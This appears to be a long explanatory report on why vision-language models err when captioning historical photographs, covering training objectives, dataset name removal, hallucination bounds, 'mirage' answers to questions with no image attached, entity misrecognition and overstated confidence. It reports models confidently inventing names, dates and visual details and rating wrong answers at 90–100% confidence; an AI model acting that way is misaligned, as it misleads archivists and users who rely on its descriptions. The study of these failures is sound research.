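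In another case, ChatGPT made both kinds of error at once. Given a scan of a video cassette with the name of a production company, "The Production Center at Arthur Young", on its cover, it described a brochure by a person called Arthur Young. The first mistake is visible in the scan, but noticing the second requires some knowledge of the company, or at least a more careful reading of its name.

ChatGPT sometimes marked a field as unknown, and the coders agreed with an average of about 81% of these entries per record. But records with an unknown field were no more accurate overall than records without one, so an archivist couldn't treat an unknown field as a sign that the rest of the record was reliable.

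### Images with little text to copy

Two studies gave models less help from labels or catalogue data. The first concerns "human zoos", exhibitions in which Western organisers put colonised people on public display, mostly between the 1870s and the 1930s. Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues (2025), in *'We can see a savage'*, uploaded 100 archive images of these exhibitions to version 6 of Midjourney, an AI image generator that can also write captions. Only 17 of the images contained a legible caption, and Midjourney often misread those. The researchers chose images that were already common online so that the model was more likely to have been trained on them.

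They then coded 2,000 captions, 20 for each image, for five kinds of harm. They found "cultural erasure" in 54.5% of the captions and "essentialism", such as describing people with generic words like "tribal", in 41.6%. These percentages aren't error rates, because a caption can contain one of these harms without stating anything false, and a wrong date might not count as any of them. Cultural erasure comes closest to contextual error because it includes assigning people to the wrong culture, but it also covers cheerful descriptions of the exhibitions and calling traditional clothes "rags".

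Midjourney's captions include clear factual errors. It described Kanak people, who are from New Caledonia in the Pacific, as an African family. In a photograph from 1931, it identified Ludwig Heck, the director of the Berlin Zoo, as Robert E. Lee, the Confederate general who died in 1870. It also described adults as children and added objects that were not in the picture.

Some of these invented objects seem to result from misidentifying the people in the picture. Midjourney added coconuts, flower skirts and palm trees when it misidentified people as Hawaiian, and boomerangs when it misidentified people as Aboriginal Australians. If this pattern is general, a contextual error, such as a wrong guess about who is in a picture, can lead to errors about what is visible in it.

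Some of Midjourney's captions contained fragments of image-generation prompts, such as an aspect ratio setting, so the results may not apply to a model asked for a catalogue entry.

People make factual errors about these exhibitions too. Alenichev and colleagues date the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago to 1883, ten years too early. None of the studies in this section measured how often archivists get names and dates wrong, so they can't show how much worse the models are.

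The second study, *Century* (Akbulut, Robinson and colleagues, 2025), is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. It contains 1,500 images of sensitive historical events, people and places from Wikipedia, about 65% of them photographs. The researchers scored four models' answers for accuracy, thoroughness and objectivity, and concluded that giving the historical context of such images was a significant challenge for the models. The benchmark treats accuracy as a single category, so it doesn't separate visible errors from contextual ones either.

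The published examples make it possible to separate claims about what is visible from claims about historical context. They come from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, which were asked to describe each image and include historical context. One photograph shows the Syrian town of Hama after the massacre of 1982. The generated caption described it as Hiroshima after the atomic bombing on 6 August 1945. The caption was right that the picture shows a ruined city, but wrong about the country, the event and the date.

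Another photograph shows Paul and Tatiana Rusesabagina, described in the study as Rwandan human rights activists, with an American ambassador. The caption said the three were African Americans and probably leaders in their community. A third image was a map with Ethiopia's name written on it, but the model described it as the Republic of Texas in 1836. Akbulut and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate failures, so the examples don't show how common such errors are.

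### The wrong photograph from Iwo Jima

The *Century* example closest to the Apollo captions is a military photograph. On 23 February 1945, during the Battle of Iwo Jima, American marines raised a flag on Mount Suribachi. The picture of them raising it became one of the best-known photographs of the Second World War. Another photograph from the same day, known as "Gung Ho", shows a group of marines posing under the raised flag. Ira Hayes, one of the men who raised the flag, appears in both.

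When the researchers gave a model the "Gung Ho" photograph, it misidentified the picture as the famous "Raising the American flag on Mount Suribachi". The generated description correctly named the battle, the mountain and the date. It also described a group of marines raising the flag as a symbol of a hard-fought victory.

Unlike caption B in the Apollo example, this caption gives the right place, date and event, but it fits a different photograph taken slightly earlier on the same mountain. Checking the date or the name of the battle would not reveal the mistake.

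The caption also wrongly describes the men in the picture as raising the flag. The model probably recognised the scene as Iwo Jima and then described the photograph people most often associate with it, much as Midjourney added boomerangs to match a guess about who was in the picture. This false detail is useful to a reviewer, who can see from the photograph that the flag is already up. If the model had given only the title, place and date, the reviewer would have needed to know that there were two photographs to catch the error.

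## Why does a captioning model write names and dates at all?

A captioning model writes names and dates because many of the captions it learned from contain them. During training, the model receives the picture and the finished caption but not the photographer's notes, and it still has to predict every word.

### What training rewards

Training uses the same product of token probabilities as caption generation, but for captions that people have already written. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *CapsFusion*, give the typical objective as a sum of logarithms, averaged over all the image-caption pairs:

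log p(t₁ | v) + log p(t₂ | t₁, v) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁, v)

As before, v stands for the visual tokens and t₁ to tₙ for the tokens of the caption. Training adjusts the model to maximize this sum. The formula treats all tokens alike, so making "Conrad" more probable increases the sum just as making "spacesuit" more probable does.

If a training caption begins "The crew of Apollo", the next token is almost certainly a number, and the model can learn this from text alone. The image can only help it predict which number. If a mission patch is legible, the model can learn to give the right number a probability close to 100%. If nothing in the picture distinguishes one mission from another, the model does best by matching how often each number follows these words in its training data.

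In an invented example, half of the captions that begin this way continue with 11 and a tenth continue with 12. A well-trained model that can't identify the mission in S69-58881 would give 11 a 50% probability and 12 a 10% probability. It will write the wrong number nine times out of ten if it picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and will write 11 every time if it always picks the most probable token.

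The model could have avoided giving a mission number by starting with "Three astronauts", but once it has written "The crew of Apollo", it has few ways to continue without one. People who don't know the mission tend to leave it out, so the model has few examples of captions that say it is unknown. After "Apollo 10", the most probable names are Stafford, Young and Cernan, so a single wrong token can lead to all the errors in caption B.

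### Taking names out of the training data

One response is to remove facts from the captions that a model can't learn from pictures. Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018) did this for *Conceptual Captions*, a dataset of about 3.3 million images with captions adapted from web alt text. Most of the alt texts that passed their filters contained proper names, which they thought would be extremely difficult for a captioning model to learn.

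To show the effect of leaving names in alt text, researchers trained a model on text that still contained them. One test photograph showed the singer Jimmy Barnes performing at the Sydney Entertainment Centre. The model captioned it as Justin Bieber performing at the Billboard Music Awards. It correctly described a singer on stage but got the singer, the event and the place wrong.

Sharma and colleagues used software to replace names in the dataset's captions with general terms and to delete dates and many locations. One alt text named Harrison Ford and Calista Flockhart at a film premiere in Deauville, France, on 5 September 2003. It became "actors attend the premiere at festival". Under the same rules, caption A would become something like "crew leaves the building". Sharma and colleagues suggested that anyone who needed names or locations treat identification as a separate task and use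 metadata.

A model trained only on captions like these is unlikely to guess names, but it is also unlikely to learn the names that a picture can support. If the training captions never mention Paris, the model can't learn from them that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The software also removed some visible facts, such as the number in "Two sculptures", which became "sculptures".

A successor dataset, *Conceptual 12M* (2021), kept most of these details because its builders thought harder training data would produce models that transferred better to other tasks. They replaced only people's names, for privacy, in about 25% of the 12.4 million alt texts. "Zanzibar" went from no occurrences in the earlier dataset to 1,138 in this one, and "Chevrolet" went from one to 12,181. Under these rules, Caption A would keep its mission number, building and liftoff time and lose only the three astronauts'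 names.

The new captions matched their images less well than those in the earlier dataset. Two annotators rated 100 of the new captions, and 76.6% counted as a good fit. The earlier figure was 90.3%, although those raters used a different scale.

### Machine-written training captions

Developers also began to train models on captions written by other captioning models, because these are tidier than alt text. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained this way described pictures in general terms and left out well-known people, places and events, a problem they call "World Knowledge Loss". They blame the older models that wrote the captions, because those models had learned from datasets such as MS-COCO and Conceptual Captions. The removal of names from Conceptual Captions in 2018 could therefore still affect models that were never trained on it directly.

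The problem did not show up on a standard test, MS-COCO, because the captions in MS-COCO contain no names, so leaving names out does not lower a model's score. The score, called CIDEr, measures how closely a generated caption's wording matches captions written by people. A model trained on 10 million machine-written captions scored 102.5, while one trained on the same number of raw web captions scored 75.1.

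Yu and colleagues had a language model merge each web caption with a machine-written one and keep the real-world details. In one example, the web caption was an advertisement for a 2016 Bloomer horse trailer, and the machine-written caption described a large horse trailer in a parking lot. The merged caption described a 2016 Bloomer trailer in the parking lot. Training on 10 million merged captions raised the MS-COCO score to 107.7, and the model also named people and places.

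The language model that merged the captions did not have the pictures as input. It could fit the year into a fluent sentence, but it couldn't check whether the year was right or visible. A captioning model trained on the merged sentence can't distinguish "2016", which came from an advertisement, from "parking lot", which came from the picture.

A language model that rewrites a web caption without access to the image can also add false details. Yu and colleagues tested LaCLIP, an earlier method that works this way. Given the text "Wedding Day Blackboard", it described a romantic photograph of two people, but the picture showed a sign asking guests for advice and wishes.

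The companies behind the leading commercial models publish little about the captions they now train on. But chatbots readily gave names and dates in the tests on news photographs, so their training evidently included such facts. These facts probably didn't come only from image captions, because a vision-language model usually starts from a language model already trained on a huge amount of text, including, no doubt, many accounts of the Apollo missions. Removing names from the image captions would leave that knowledge in place, though it would probably make the model less likely to use it when describing a picture.

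### Facts that appear only once

Matching the frequencies in the training data leads to false statements even if every training caption is true. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a version of this for text in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. They call a language model calibrated if the facts it generates with a given probability occur about that often, on average, in real text. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration.

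The proof covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts by a rule. Kalai and Vempala's example is what someone had for lunch last Tuesday. The day a photographer shot a particular street scene is a similar kind of fact.

Some arbitrary facts appear many times in the training data, some appear once and many never appear. The share of all mentions that are of facts appearing only once is a good estimate of how often the next fact will be new. If 20% of the sightings in a birdwatcher's log are of species that appear in it only once, about 20% of future sightings will probably be of species not yet in the log. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimate.

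A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to facts that it never saw in training. It can't tell which of the unseen possibilities are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. Kalai and Vempala show that, with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data:

hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 300 × (T / F) − 7 / √n

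- S is the number of facts that occur exactly once, divided by n.
- M measures how far the model is from being calibrated.
- T is the number of true facts, and F is the number of plausible false ones.
- n is the number of training documents, each containing at most one fact.

The formula assumes that the training data has no errors and that all the unseen possibilities are equally likely to be true.

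In an invented example, a million captions each state one fact, a combination of photographer, place and day. If 200,000 of these facts occur only once, S is 0.2. If M is 0.02 and there are 300,000 plausible false combinations for every true one, the bound is 0.2 − 0.02 − 0.001 − 0.007 = 0.172, so at least 17% of the facts the model generates would be false.

The launch date of Apollo 12 appears in so many places that the bound gives no reason to expect errors about it. If a model gets that date wrong, the more likely cause is that it hasn't recognised the mission. The date on the back of a newspaper print is different because it may appear in the training data only once or not at all.

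### How far the result applies to photographs

Kalai and Vempala's model generates text without a prompt, whereas a captioning model responds to an image. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extend the result to models that respond to prompts. Here S is the share of training examples whose prompt appears only once with an answer. They also asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

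The prompts can include images, so a photograph and a question about its date could count as one prompt. The correction for sample size is larger than in the earlier formula, at about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion.

The extended proof assumes that the right answer is random and unrelated to the prompt. That is roughly true of a stranger's name and birthday, but photographs usually contain some clues. Cars and clothes may narrow a street scene down to a decade, though there may be no clue to which of that decade's more than 3,600 days is the right one. The result is therefore more relevant to exact dates than to approximate ones.

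It also assumes that the prompts in use resemble those in the training data. Prompts with previously undigitised prints from a local archive may not, and Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when prompts differ from those in training.

The argument doesn't apply to facts that a model could check against its input. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for a model to make errors about a document in its input, because it could in principle compare its output with the document. By the same reasoning, the bound doesn't explain why Gemini misread "Plum Island" on the back of a print or why a model might miscount birds. These errors come from poor reading or poor vision, and better models can reduce them.

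The bound also doesn't make hallucination inevitable. It covers base models, which have only learned to predict their training data. Later training can reduce hallucinations but make the model less calibrated. A model can avoid hallucinations entirely by answering "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact, although common scoring rules discourage that answer. For photographs, the result suggests that errors will be more common for rare facts, but it doesn't provide error rates.

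### Describing pictures that aren't there

If a picture contains no clue to its date, a model can date it little better than it could with no picture at all. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested what models do without a picture in *Mirage*. They wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as X-rays, birds, newspapers and paintings, and sent them to models without attaching any images. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

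On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Asadi and colleagues call these answers mirages. Gemini 3 Pro read the number BYR 3342 on a Texas licence plate, counted 98 people in a crowd and attributed a painting to Giotto. When asked what language a newspaper was in, it answered Spanish and cited the mastheads of two newspapers. On a lower reasoning setting, the same model answered Chinese and quoted Chinese phrases.

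GPT-5 graded the answers by checking whether they mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. All other answers counted as mirages, which could include confident answers with little visual detail, so the rate may be somewhat too high. However, tests of these models often include an instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, and this instruction raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of the models.

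Mirages were less common in the companies' consumer apps than in their developer interfaces, but telling a model that the message had one attachment made them much more common in both. An archive that captions thousands of photographs automatically would normally use a developer interface, so a failed upload could produce a complete and plausible catalogue entry for a picture the model never received.

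A detailed description is evidence that a model used a picture only if the model gives such descriptions less often without one. Suppose a model always gives confident detail when it uses a picture, and 60% of the time when there is no picture. A detailed answer then multiplies the odds that the model used a picture by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. If the model gives confident detail 95% of the time without a picture, the odds barely change. Even saying that a name tag reads "Conrad" is weak evidence that the model read a name tag, because models also quote writing from pictures that don't exist.

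Correct answers don't prove that a model used the image either. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of visual understanding with the images removed, and the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy on average. The answer can often be guessed from the wording of the question. A small text-only model, trained on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays, scored higher than the leading vision-language models and radiologists on new questions from the same test.

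*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the training objective. Training examples normally include the right image, so nothing in training determines how the model should respond when the image is missing. The model may respond as if it had received the kind of image that usually goes with the question. Noteworthy pictures are more likely to be in training data, which could be why Gemini's mirages of medical images so often included serious diseases.

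### What models do with pictures they receive

The mirage experiments show what models can do without an image, so they don't establish that models ignore the images they receive, and Asadi and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim this. Another of their experiments is evidence that models do use the images. They took MMMU-Pro, a test with questions from many academic subjects, and removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 428 of the 1,730 questions. With the images restored, the three models answered between 67% and 73% of these correctly, which they could hardly have done without using the images.

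The same procedure gave a very different result on MicroVQA, which tests models on microscope images. The models answered only 15–23% of the remaining questions correctly, about the same as random guessing among five options. A model can therefore use one kind of picture well but hardly use another.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 science questions with and without the images. The models answered 35.5% correctly with the images and 21.0% without them. For ten of the models, the wording or format of the questions also differed between the two versions, so the images may not account for the whole gap. When the images were missing, only 9.2% of the answers explicitly mentioned it.

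Models also differ in whether they answer without an image. In the 2026 study *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Gemma-4-26B, when it was not given the chest X-ray, declined every question about whether a finding was present. Mistral-Small-4-119B kept 86% of its correct answers without the X-rays, mostly by answering "no", which is often right because most X-rays don't show most diseases.

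Ahmed and colleagues' account also suggests why a model might use a picture for some words but not others. They prove that the gap in training performance between the best possible model that uses images and the best that ignores them equals the information the images add to the text. If the images add little, training does little to push the model to use them. Across ten subject areas, they found that having the image raised accuracy by between about 1 and 77 percentage points.

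The same reasoning applies to the number after "Apollo". Suppose that four missions are equally common in the training captions and that one picture in ten shows a legible patch. Without the pictures, the model's uncertainty about the number is 2 bits, or two yes-or-no questions. With them, it is still 2 bits for the nine pictures in ten without a legible patch and zero for the other, an average of 1.8 bits. Learning to read the patches would therefore improve the model's average score on this token by only 0.2 bits. The picture is far more useful for predicting "three astronauts", so training more strongly reinforces using it for those words.

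*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of mirages when a model does have the image. The researchers asked two open models the same questions with and without the image. They labelled an answer given with the image as mirage-like if the model gave the same answer in similar words without it, and as genuine if the model had instead said that it needed the image. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish the two kinds of answer using the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing a question and answer.

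On pairs of answers about the same image, the basic probes using the main stream of activations were right up to 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words of the answers generally did worse, so the activations seem to contain information that the wording doesn't.

Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages have two causes. A model may answer from the wording of the question alone, for example by writing "11" for an Apollo photograph because that number often follows "Apollo". Or it may form an internal representation of something that isn't in the picture, such as an Apollo 11 patch on a blank sleeve. Ben-Levi and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because their evidence is correlational. Their labels are also uncertain, since a model can use an image and still give the answer it would have given without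 one.

All of these experiments used questions, mostly from medicine and science, rather than captions for historical photographs. But the comparison they rely on is easy to repeat for a caption. If a model gives the same date with and without the image, and the rest of the request is the same, the date probably didn't come from the photograph.

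## Why does it pick the wrong person, vehicle, place or date?

A captioning model can use the picture and still write the wrong name. To date a photograph of a rocket crew with no legible writing in it, the model has to recognize the crew and then recall when they flew. A mistake in either step gives a wrong date. Recent tests suggest that recognition is usually the weaker step.

### Recognition and recall

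In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the two steps separately for four models that reason at length before answering: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer 30B. They used 1,257 questions from ViQuAE, a benchmark in which only the image shows which person or thing a question is about. For example, if a question asks when "this tower" was built, the model has to recognise the Eiffel Tower before it can answer.

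The researchers used a separate model, GPT-6 Luna, to check each wrong answer and its reasoning for whether the answering model had mistaken the entity for a different one. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers involved such a mistake. When the researchers repeated those questions with the entity's name in place of the image, the models answered 84.9% of them correctly, which is about 65% of all the questions they had first answered wrong.

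These were fairly small models, and ViQuAE's questions cover subjects that probably appeared in their training data. Supplying the name of a local shopkeeper in an archive photograph would help much less, because the model is unlikely to have learned any facts about that person.

Some facts also depend on the date. *MINED* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) tested 15 models on facts that change over time, such as which club a pictured footballer plays for. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85% on questions that gave a specific date but only 34% on questions about the present, probably in part because its training data was out of date. Historical captions have a similar problem. John Young was command module pilot on Apollo 10 and commander of Apollo 16, so a model that recognises his face still needs the mission or the date to give his role.

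A model can fail to recognise an entity because it never learned about that entity, or because the picture gave it too little evidence. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) used simple classifiers on the internal features of four models to tell these two causes apart. The best classifier using features from the visual tokens averaged 95.9 out of 100. A similar classifier averaged 85.4 at separating entities the models recognised from those they did not. A model's activations can therefore indicate fairly well that it hasn't recognised the subject, even if its caption names the subject without hedging.

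### What a distinctive detail adds

Min and colleagues noticed that successful reasoning often mentioned one distinctive detail. In one example, a painting shows two bearded men in reddish robes. Reasoning that covered only the robes, the dim room and a book led to the wrong painting, *The Two Doctors*. Reasoning that mentioned two keys beside the seated man led to Saint Peter, who is traditionally shown with keys, and then to the correct answer, Saints Peter and Paul.

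To test whether such details matter, the researchers chose questions that a model had answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts, so it evidently had the necessary knowledge but didn't always use it. For each question, they took one failed chain of reasoning and cut it off just before the first wrong name. They then added a distinctive detail, a general description of the image or nothing, and let the model continue eight times.

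The distinctive detail raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points compared with inserting nothing, and the general description raised it by 2.1 points. When the researchers inserted the text just after the wrong name instead, the detail still raised accuracy by 7.2 points, but the description lowered it by 0.7 points.

The way the researchers chose the details partly explains the size of this difference. GPT-6.1 Sol, which had the correct answers, proposed the details. GPT-6 Luna then removed any that were not visible or that gave the answer away, and kept only those from which it could name the entity without the image. Every remaining detail was therefore already known to be enough for at least one model to identify the entity.

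Finding the detail without help is harder. Min and colleagues trained two models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, using an extra reward for mentioning such details. Average accuracy on three recognition tests rose by only about 2 points.

A model captioning S69-58881 would get closer to the right crew by noticing a legible mission patch, but not by describing the suits and the waving at greater length.

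### How one wrong identification spreads

If a model mistakes Conrad for Stafford in that photograph but recalls every fact correctly, it will write something like caption B. All the false claims come from that one mistake, and each would be true of Stafford's flight.

An invented example shows how strongly such errors cluster. A model identifies the mission correctly in 60% of crew photographs and then recalls each of eight facts about that mission correctly 98% of the time. The share of captions with all eight facts right is:

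0.6 × 0.98⁸ ≈ 0.51

About half of this model's captions would be perfect, and in the 40% with the wrong mission, nearly every mission-specific fact would be wrong. If each fact had the same overall accuracy but the errors were independent, only about 1% of captions would have all eight facts right.

Agreement between the facts in a caption is therefore weak evidence that they describe the picture. Some facts can also be correct when the identification is wrong. Captions A and B name the same building, so confirming the building doesn't confirm the crew. But if an archivist finds that one mission-specific fact is wrong, all the others become doubtful too.

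### How often models recognise what they see

*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the broadest recent test of recognition. It has 3,500 questions in nine categories that ask a model to name what a picture shows. The researchers excluded pictures with labels, watermarks or other writing that would give away the answer. The name has to be specific, so "dog" is wrong for a picture of a Bichon Frise.

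Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly (47.4%), followed by Moonshot's own Kimi K2.5 (46.3%). The table gives separate scores for three categories that matter for captions. Each score combines the share of all questions that a model answered correctly with the share it got right among those it attempted.

| Model | Vehicles | Places | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.4 | 46.8 | 50.9 |
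| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.1 | 44.7 | Not scored |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.5 | 36.5 | Not scored |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.7 | 29.1 | Not scored |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 28.8 | 24.8 | 26.2 |
| GLM-4.6V | 18.6 | 21.5 | 10.7 |

These scores are low partly by design. Zhou and colleagues tried each question on five leading models, then removed the questions that all five answered correctly and some other easy ones. All five failed on 28% of the remaining questions. The scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't show how often a model would misname the subject of an ordinary photograph.

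Newer models score higher, but they took a version of the test that required them to give an answer, so their scores can't be reliably compared with the earlier ones. In results published in July 2026, Kimi (2026) reported scores of 56.7 for Claude Fable 5, 51.0 for Kimi K3 and 41.8 for GPT 5.6 Sol.

Rare entities were harder for models to recognise. Zhou and colleagues estimated how common each entity was from how often its name appeared in a large collection of image captions. The questions that most models answered correctly were mainly about common names, and the hardest questions tended to be about rare ones. This fits the previous section's argument about rare facts.

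The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which names were right. Asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 100%, most models gave between 90% and 100% for most answers. Gemini 3 Pro gave at least 95% in more than 85% of cases, although it got fewer than half of the questions right. Zhou and colleagues grouped the answers by stated confidence and calculated an average gap:

calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group / all answers) × |accuracy − stated confidence|

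In an invented example, a model is 95% confident in 80 of its 100 answers and gets half of those right. It is 50% confident in the other 20 and gets 30% of those right. Its calibration error is 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.20, or 40 percentage points. Of the five models in this part of the study, Kimi K2.5 had the lowest error, at 37.9 points. Gemini 3 Pro's was 44.0.

### People

Most of the commercial models have no score for people because they refused too many of the questions. Zhou and colleagues attribute the refusals to privacy and safety rules, so the refusals don't show whether the models could recognise the faces.

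Open models refuse less often, but some are poor at recognising faces. In a pilot experiment for *VLMs Need Words* (2026), InternVL3.5-14B was asked to name four celebrities from four pictures each. It named Barack Obama and Donald Trump correctly every time, but recognised the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo only once. It called him the actor Paul Walker once and said twice that it couldn't identify him.

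It misidentified Lionel Messi in all four pictures, answering Ronaldo twice, the actor Chris Hemsworth once and the American football player Aaron Hernandez once. Sixteen pictures are far too few to estimate an error rate, but Messi must be among the most photographed people alive, so fame alone doesn't guarantee recognition. A model can also default to a more famous person, as may have happened when chatbots called Pope Leo "Francis".

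Astronauts in pressure suits are presumably harder than celebrities, especially if a helmet covers part of the face.

### Vehicles

Telling similar types apart, such as two versions of an airliner, is called fine-grained recognition. One established test of this, FGVC Aircraft, has 100 categories of aircraft, according to *Towards Fine-Grained Recognition with Large Visual Language Models* (2025). But *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that the usual benchmarks for vision-language models focus on reasoning and language and overlook this ability. A high score on a general test is therefore weak evidence that a model can identify an aircraft.

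The vehicle scores from WorldVQA are more relevant, but they are based on only about 300 questions. These range from identifying the model of a Chinese J-20 fighter to naming a car accessory, a roll cage. The results don't give separate error rates for aircraft or ships.

A caption may also need to identify an individual vehicle, not just its type. Apollo 10 and Apollo 12 both flew on Saturn V rockets, which look nearly the same in most photographs. Sister ships are also built to the same plan. Telling them apart usually requires a serial number, a hull number or the archive's records. WorldVQA leaves out pictures that show such numbers, so its scores don't measure how well a model reads a tail number.

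A model that recognises the type of ship or rocket but not the individual one is likely to name the best-known ship in the class or the rocket's best-known flight, just as it is likely to complete "The crew of Apollo" with the number of the best-known mission.

### Places

Places can be easier to identify because a photograph often contains several independent clues. That may be why three ChatGPT models beat Google Lens in Bellingcat's test. Google Lens mainly searches for similar pictures online, so it works best when someone has already photographed the same view. A vision-language model can also combine clues, such as a road marking with a roof style or a type of tree.

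If the clues are too general, the model may choose another place of the same kind, as chatbots did with the beach resort of Noordwijk. Min and colleagues give a similar example, an aerial view of red-brick university buildings and a large white domed stadium. One chain of reasoning treated these features as typical of the American Midwest and arrived at the University of Northern Iowa. Another correctly identified the stadium as the Carrier Dome at Syracuse University in New York.

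Many of the things that could help identify an old photograph no longer exist. A demolished street can't be matched to a recent picture, and a shop sign helps only if some record of the shop survives. Even so, models seem to recognise the country of an old photograph more easily than its period. *AnachroBench* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 84 photographs from between 1870 and 1929 and asked them to choose the country and the period from three options each. The models chose the right country for 68% to 98% of the photographs and the right period for 32% to 81%. Guessing would get about 33% right on either question.

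Every model scored at least 15 points higher on countries. The researchers picked these 84 photographs because models struggled with edited versions of them, so the exact percentages may not apply to other collections.

### Dates from objects and faces

A picture can support a rough date if it shows something that changed over time. *Photo Dating by Facial Age Aggregation* (Paplhám and Franc, 2025) lists cars, clothing, hairstyles, buildings and the colours of different film stocks as clues that earlier dating methods used. An object gives an earliest possible date more reliably than a latest one. A photo of a car must have been taken after the car was built, but it could have been taken many years later because people keep driving old cars.

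Paplhám and Franc use faces instead. If a system can identify a person whose birth year is known, it can estimate the person's age from the picture and add the two numbers. Neither the identity nor the age is certain, so their method works with probabilities. For a picture with one face, it comes to:

p(year | face) = sum over possible people of p(person | face) × p(age = year − birth year | face)

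When a picture shows several faces, the method combines the evidence from all of them. Paplhám and Franc report that it clearly outperformed methods based on the whole scene, particularly when a picture contained several identifiable people. They tested it on film and television stills, using the release year as an approximate date. The method is of little use for photographs of people nobody can identify.

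A wrong name can also shift a date. In the 1931 photograph that Midjourney captioned, Ludwig Heck was about 70. Adding 70 to his birth year, 1860, gives 1930. Midjourney named him as Robert E. Lee, who was born in 1807. Adding 70 to that year gives 1877, seven years after Lee died.

In other cases, the same kind of mistake would go unnoticed. Confusing Conrad, Stafford and Young wouldn't change the estimated year, because all three were born in 1930. Even with perfect identification, age estimates accurate to the year couldn't distinguish a date in May 1969, when Apollo 10 flew, from one in November, when Apollo 12 flew.

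The formula includes every plausible person, but a captioning model writes one name, and the words that follow depend on it. If the model was 60% sure of one man and 40% sure of another born 20 years later, the caption will usually give a date that fits the first man and not mention the second.

What a model learns about dates also depends on which pictures institutions have kept and digitised. Schneider and Bell (2026) call this "temporal entanglement" in *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision–Language Models*. They studied 6,000 artworks made between 1401 and 2000 and found that models' representations of the images contain usable information about dates but also systematic biases. They also cite earlier work in which OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, dated historical press photographs poorly and with bias.

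Schneider and Bell's system predicts a central year and a range intended to contain the right year 80% of the time. For many archive photographs, a range reflects the uncertainty about the date better than an exact year does, but any bias in the collection used for training also biases the range.

### The pull of famous pictures

Recognising a scene can also cause errors if the picture differs from the one the model learned. The misidentified photograph from Iwo Jima was probably a case of this. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect systematically by editing well-known photographs, film stills and artworks. The benchmark contains 1,359 edits that each contradict one checkable fact; one places George Orwell, who died in 1950, at the 1986 World Cup final. It also has 148 edits that contradict no fact, such as a change to an unnamed bystander, and 474 unedited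 originals.

For 132 of the pictures, the researchers replaced a public figure's face with an artificial one and asked 36 models who was in the picture. Six models named the removed person in at least half of their answers, and the highest rate was 72.7%. The models couldn't have got the name from the face, so they must have used the rest of the scene and what they had learned about the original.

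A person might make the same mistake, because the editing left the clothes, setting and composition in place and the question gave no hint that anything was wrong. The answers to a second question, whether the picture was authentic, are therefore stronger evidence of a problem. Qwen3-VL-235B named the removed person and called the picture authentic in 53.8% of its answers, compared with 37.1% for Kimi K3, 32.6% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 19.7% for GPT-5.6.

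An inability to tell faces apart explains only some of these errors. When shown the faces on their own, Kimi K3 could tell the replacement from the original in 55 of 119 cases. Yet in those 55 cases, it still judged the complete photograph authentic 63.6% of the time. It also detected the replacement in 70.5% of cases when the new face belonged to a different celebrity, but in only 30.3% when the face was unknown.

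To test whether recognising the scene was responsible, Bao and colleagues used 145 pictures in which they had inserted a wrong public figure away from the main subject. They cropped each picture to remove the famous composition but keep the inserted person and some people nearby. In some conditions, they added a true sentence giving the event and date. The table shows how often selected models both called the picture fake and identified either the inserted person or the fact that the edit contradicted.

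| Model | Whole picture | Whole picture with caption | Cropped picture with caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.2% | 33.1% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.6 | 14.5% | 13.1% | 16.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 15.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 3.4% | 2.1% | 8.3% |

The true caption didn't help when models had the whole picture. When the picture was cropped and the caption stayed the same, all 21 models that usually recognised the scenes and detected at least a tenth of the edits did 1.3 to 8.9 times better. Flipping the whole picture left to right changed recognition and detection much less, so altering the image was not enough by itself.

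Bao and colleagues infer that a model that recognises a famous scene tends to judge the remembered picture instead of the edited one, and they describe their results as consistent with this explanation. Cropping may also help by making the inserted face larger in the copy the model receives. Models that rarely recognised the scenes gained almost nothing from cropping, which is evidence against this second explanation, but many of them may have been too weak to benefit from a larger face.

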